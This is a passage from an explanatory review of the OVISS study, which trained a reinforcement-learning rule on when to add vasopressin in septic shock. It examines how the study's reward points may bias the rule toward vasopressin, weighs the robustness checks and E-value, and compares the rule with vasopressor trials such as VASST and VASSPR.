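The same questions arise for a policy that has already attracted clinicians' attention. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examines when to add vasopressin, a hormone that tightens the arteries, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. For each hour, it could recommend either starting vasopressin or waiting. They then compared its recommendations with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients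 at 227 other hospitals.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The reward has five parts: mortality, lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises critical care studies, lists the points:

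| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | -20, in the last hour |
| Each hour alive | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Pressure below 65 rises to 65 or more over the next four hours | +1 |
| SOFA falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The mortality part alone can produce strange results. The Bottom Line points out that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours gets 24 points, and so does one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the patient who died scores slightly higher, at 22.8 compared with 21.4.

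The Bottom Line also objects that the reward depends on SOFA scores from several hours later. Q-learning already counts future rewards, so the program can count one improvement several times. Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls by one point at hour 16 and stays there. If the program compares each hour's score with the score six hours later, each hour from hour 10 to hour 15 earns 3 points. The one-point fall then earns 18 points in total, while a death subtracts 20. Leaving aside the points for hours alive, the fall counts as much as an increase of 90 percentage points in the chance of survival. In Raghu and colleagues' reward, it counted as much as an increase of 0.4 percentage points.

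### Does the reward favour vasopressin by construction?

*ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, warns that repeated small rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. It mentions the points for reducing vasopressors, but neither it nor The Bottom Line discusses whether the reward favours vasopressin in particular. The argument below, that it probably does, is an untested inference from the list of points and from earlier trials.

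Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors who add it can reduce the norepinephrine dose. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a 2026 review, the two large randomized trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed this reduction but did not show lower mortality overall. A policy rewarded for lowering the norepinephrine dose will therefore tend to add vasopressin, whether or not the patient benefits. A reward for raising low blood pressure has the same effect.

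The SOFA part of the reward probably adds to this. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the original SOFA table, which gives 4 cardiovascular points for norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min, 3 for a lower dose, and none for vasopressin. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is stable on norepinephrine at 0.12 µg/kg/min. Her doctor starts vasopressin at hour 10 and lowers the norepinephrine to 0.08 by hour 16, and her pressure stays the same. Her SOFA score improves by one point, although none of her organs has improved. The program receives 18 points for the SOFA score and 4 for the norepinephrine, and the total of 22 is larger than the penalty for a death.

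The size of this bonus depends on timing. If the norepinephrine dose falls only an hour after vasopressin starts, the program earns 4 of the 22 points after the start of vasopressin and the other 18 in the hours before, while the doctor is still waiting to start it. The look-ahead windows can therefore also reward delay, which makes the net effect hard to predict from the formula alone.

Patient records usually make treatments that sicker patients receive more often look worse than they are, which would tend to make the program recommend vasopressin less. It still recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, which could reflect the bonus, a real benefit that doctors are missing, or both.

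Kalimouttou and colleagues also estimated the rule's advantage over the doctors separately for each part of the reward. It was 35 points for the norepinephrine dose, 29 for mortality and 25 for lactate. This pattern fits the suspicion, but the intervals overlap. The mortality figure is puzzling because preventing every death in the outside hospitals, where about 41% of patients died, would recover only about 8 points of penalty. Unless the researchers rescaled the parts, most of the 29 points must come from additional hours alive in the record, which a patient can gain by staying in shock longer.

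A researcher could fairly easily check whether the reward has a built-in bias toward vasopressin by retraining the program without the norepinephrine points and with a SOFA score that leaves out its cardiovascular part. If the new rule still gave vasopressin to nearly nine patients in ten, the way the reward was constructed would not explain the result.

### The equal-weights check

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested one other reward, in which every part had the same weight. The results were no longer statistically significant with this reward, or when they used two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio for death when doctors' decisions matched the rule rose from 0.81 to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11).

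The two critiques interpret the equal-weights result differently. The Bottom Line treats it as a sign of fragility, because a small change to the reward stopped the program from finding a better policy. Murray and colleagues object that equal weights make death count for even less, so the check changed the reward in the wrong direction. They ask for a version in which the measurement points can never exceed the penalty for death.

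Murray and colleagues are right that this check can't show whether the measurements were driving the recommendations, because a result can also lose significance when the estimate becomes noisier. But accounts differ on what the researchers changed. The Bottom Line says they equalized only the parts other than mortality. If so, the main change was to the 3 points for SOFA, and a rule that depends on those points depends on a number nobody has justified.

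In the reward that Murray and colleagues want, the penalty for death would have to exceed 720 points, even without discounting, compared with 20 in the original. Measurements can add as many as 6 points per hour, and the longest records cover 120 hours. With a penalty that large, it seems simpler to train a second policy on survival alone and see how often it recommends vasopressin.

### What the odds ratio adds

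The rule beat the doctors by 31 points (interval 15 to 52) on the reward it was trained on, but that comparison favors the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues also recorded whether the doctor's decision matched the rule each hour, and compared deaths after adjusting for the patient's recorded condition and treatment. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is the study's best evidence, because counting deaths doesn't depend on the choice of reward.

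It is still a comparison of patients whom doctors chose to treat differently. To show how easily a hidden difference between them could explain the result, the researchers report an *E-value* of 1.46. The standard calculation first converts the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio, RR = √(1/0.81) = 1.11, and then uses

E = RR + √(RR × (RR - 1)) = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

A hidden factor with a risk ratio of 1.46 for both following the rule and surviving could account for the whole association between the two. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. Murray and colleagues name some candidates missing from the data, such as suitable early antibiotics and control of the source of infection. Good early antibiotics could plausibly matter that much.

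Few patients received exactly what the rule recommended. The rule and the doctors both started vasopressin for 2,362 patients, but only 338 of them (14%) received it in the hour the rule recommended. According to The Bottom Line, such limited overlap can make the weighted results unstable.

A small study from November 2026, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026), gives another reason for caution. It covered 155 patients in a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, and not before. When doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% of patients died, compared with 52.6% when they did not, and the difference remained after adjustment. But the OVISS rule conflicts with this protocol, since it would start vasopressin below that dose in more than half of its patients. If following either rule is associated with fewer deaths,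 the association may partly reflect something else, such as better organized care or more typical patients.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also found that their rule did better than three simple ones. Murray and colleagues argue that these simple rules act too late to be useful comparisons. One applies only when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, and they suggest 0.25 instead. There is little reason to prefer a learned rule unless it does better than the threshold a sensible doctor would use.

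### An order for testing

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six steps, in order: a clinically sensible problem, records that can support the comparison, an estimate of the policy's value, stress tests, a prospective study, and monitoring after launch. The steps apply to healthcare reinforcement learning in general, but they can be adapted to compare policies trained on different rewards. A team would score the policies on the outcome alone, then vary the reward, check subgroups, ask clinicians to review the recommendations, and finally run a trial.

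Outcome-only scoring comes first because it applies the same test to every policy and measures something that matters to patients. Zhao recommends using at least two kinds of off-policy estimate where possible, on patients whose data wasn't used for tuning, and treats a disagreement between the estimates as a result. The scores will often be too noisy to separate the policies, in which case the team should report a tie. For example, with an effective sample of 50 patients and a death rate of 20%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points. Scoring with a more frequent reward may produce narrower confidence intervals, but it changes what is being measured.

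Next, the team would retrain each policy with other reward weights and score each resulting policy on the rewards used to train the others, as Roggeveen and colleagues did. It helps to report how the treatment changes as well as the score. For OVISS, the most informative number would be the share of patients who receive vasopressin under each version of the reward. Zhao asks for the range of conditions in which a policy remains acceptable, and a range of reward weights is a good example.

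An average can hide harm to a small group. Kalimouttou and colleagues found no significant differences by sex, race or age, but Zhao warns that failing to find a difference in noisy data is not evidence of equal effects. Results should also be checked separately by severity and by hospital. The sickest patients have the most points to gain and the fewest untreated patients for comparison. In the 628 Californian patients set aside for testing, the rule's advantage was 15 points, with an interval from -48 to 129.

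Clinicians can catch faults that the scores miss, such as the ventilator model's bias against one setting. In OVISS, they might review the quarter of recommendations that start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 µg/kg/min or less. The Bottom Line notes that the learning method, fitted Q-iteration, can select a treatment that no doctor ever gave in a similar state, without penalty. However, clinicians can't tell whether a plausible recommendation saves lives just by reviewing it.

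Only a prospective study can answer that. Zhao suggests beginning with a silent trial, in which the system makes recommendations that don't affect care, and then moving to limited advice and a controlled trial as the risk permits. The researchers should decide beforehand when doctors may override the system and how to count patients whose doctors do so. Zhao also proposes that researchers report the highest rung each study has reached, which for both medR and OVISS would be a retrospective one.

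### Has any trial reported?

No randomized trial of the OVISS rule, or of any policy from the medR or ventilator studies, appears to have reported results. The AI Clinician has come closer to clinical use. A registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study in which intensive care doctors evaluate the system as it runs in real time, but its 64 participants are far too few to measure an effect on deaths. Randomized studies are more common in mobile health, according to Zhao, but they often measure short-term changes in behaviour rather than lasting health.

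Clinicians are already discussing the OVISS rule. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a commentary published by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, calls the study "outstanding and well-designed" and does not discuss the reward. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, cites OVISS among the evidence for starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, is more careful. She says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

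Trials of vasopressin give limited support to starting it early. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, for vasopressin and similar drugs. In VASST, 35.8% of the less severely ill patients given vasopressin had died by day 90, compared with 46.1% of those given norepinephrine alone. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* points out that nobody has confirmed this subgroup result.

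*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a more direct test of timing. The trial assigned each hospital to one of two thresholds for starting vasopressin and later switched it to the other. Doctors were to start the drug when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. In October 2026, the Europa Press news report *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* said that a study by researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City, apparently this trial, had found no improvement in survival from giving the drug earlier.

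If the report concerns VASSPR, it weakens the simple interpretation of OVISS, that doctors should start vasopressin sooner. It does not refute the learned rule, which also uses lactate, SOFA score and the time since shock began, and might identify the patients who benefit. To test the rule, a trial would have to assign patients or hospitals to it, preferably with a fixed threshold such as 0.25 µg/kg/min as the comparison, so that any difference in deaths would come from the rule's choice of patients and timing.
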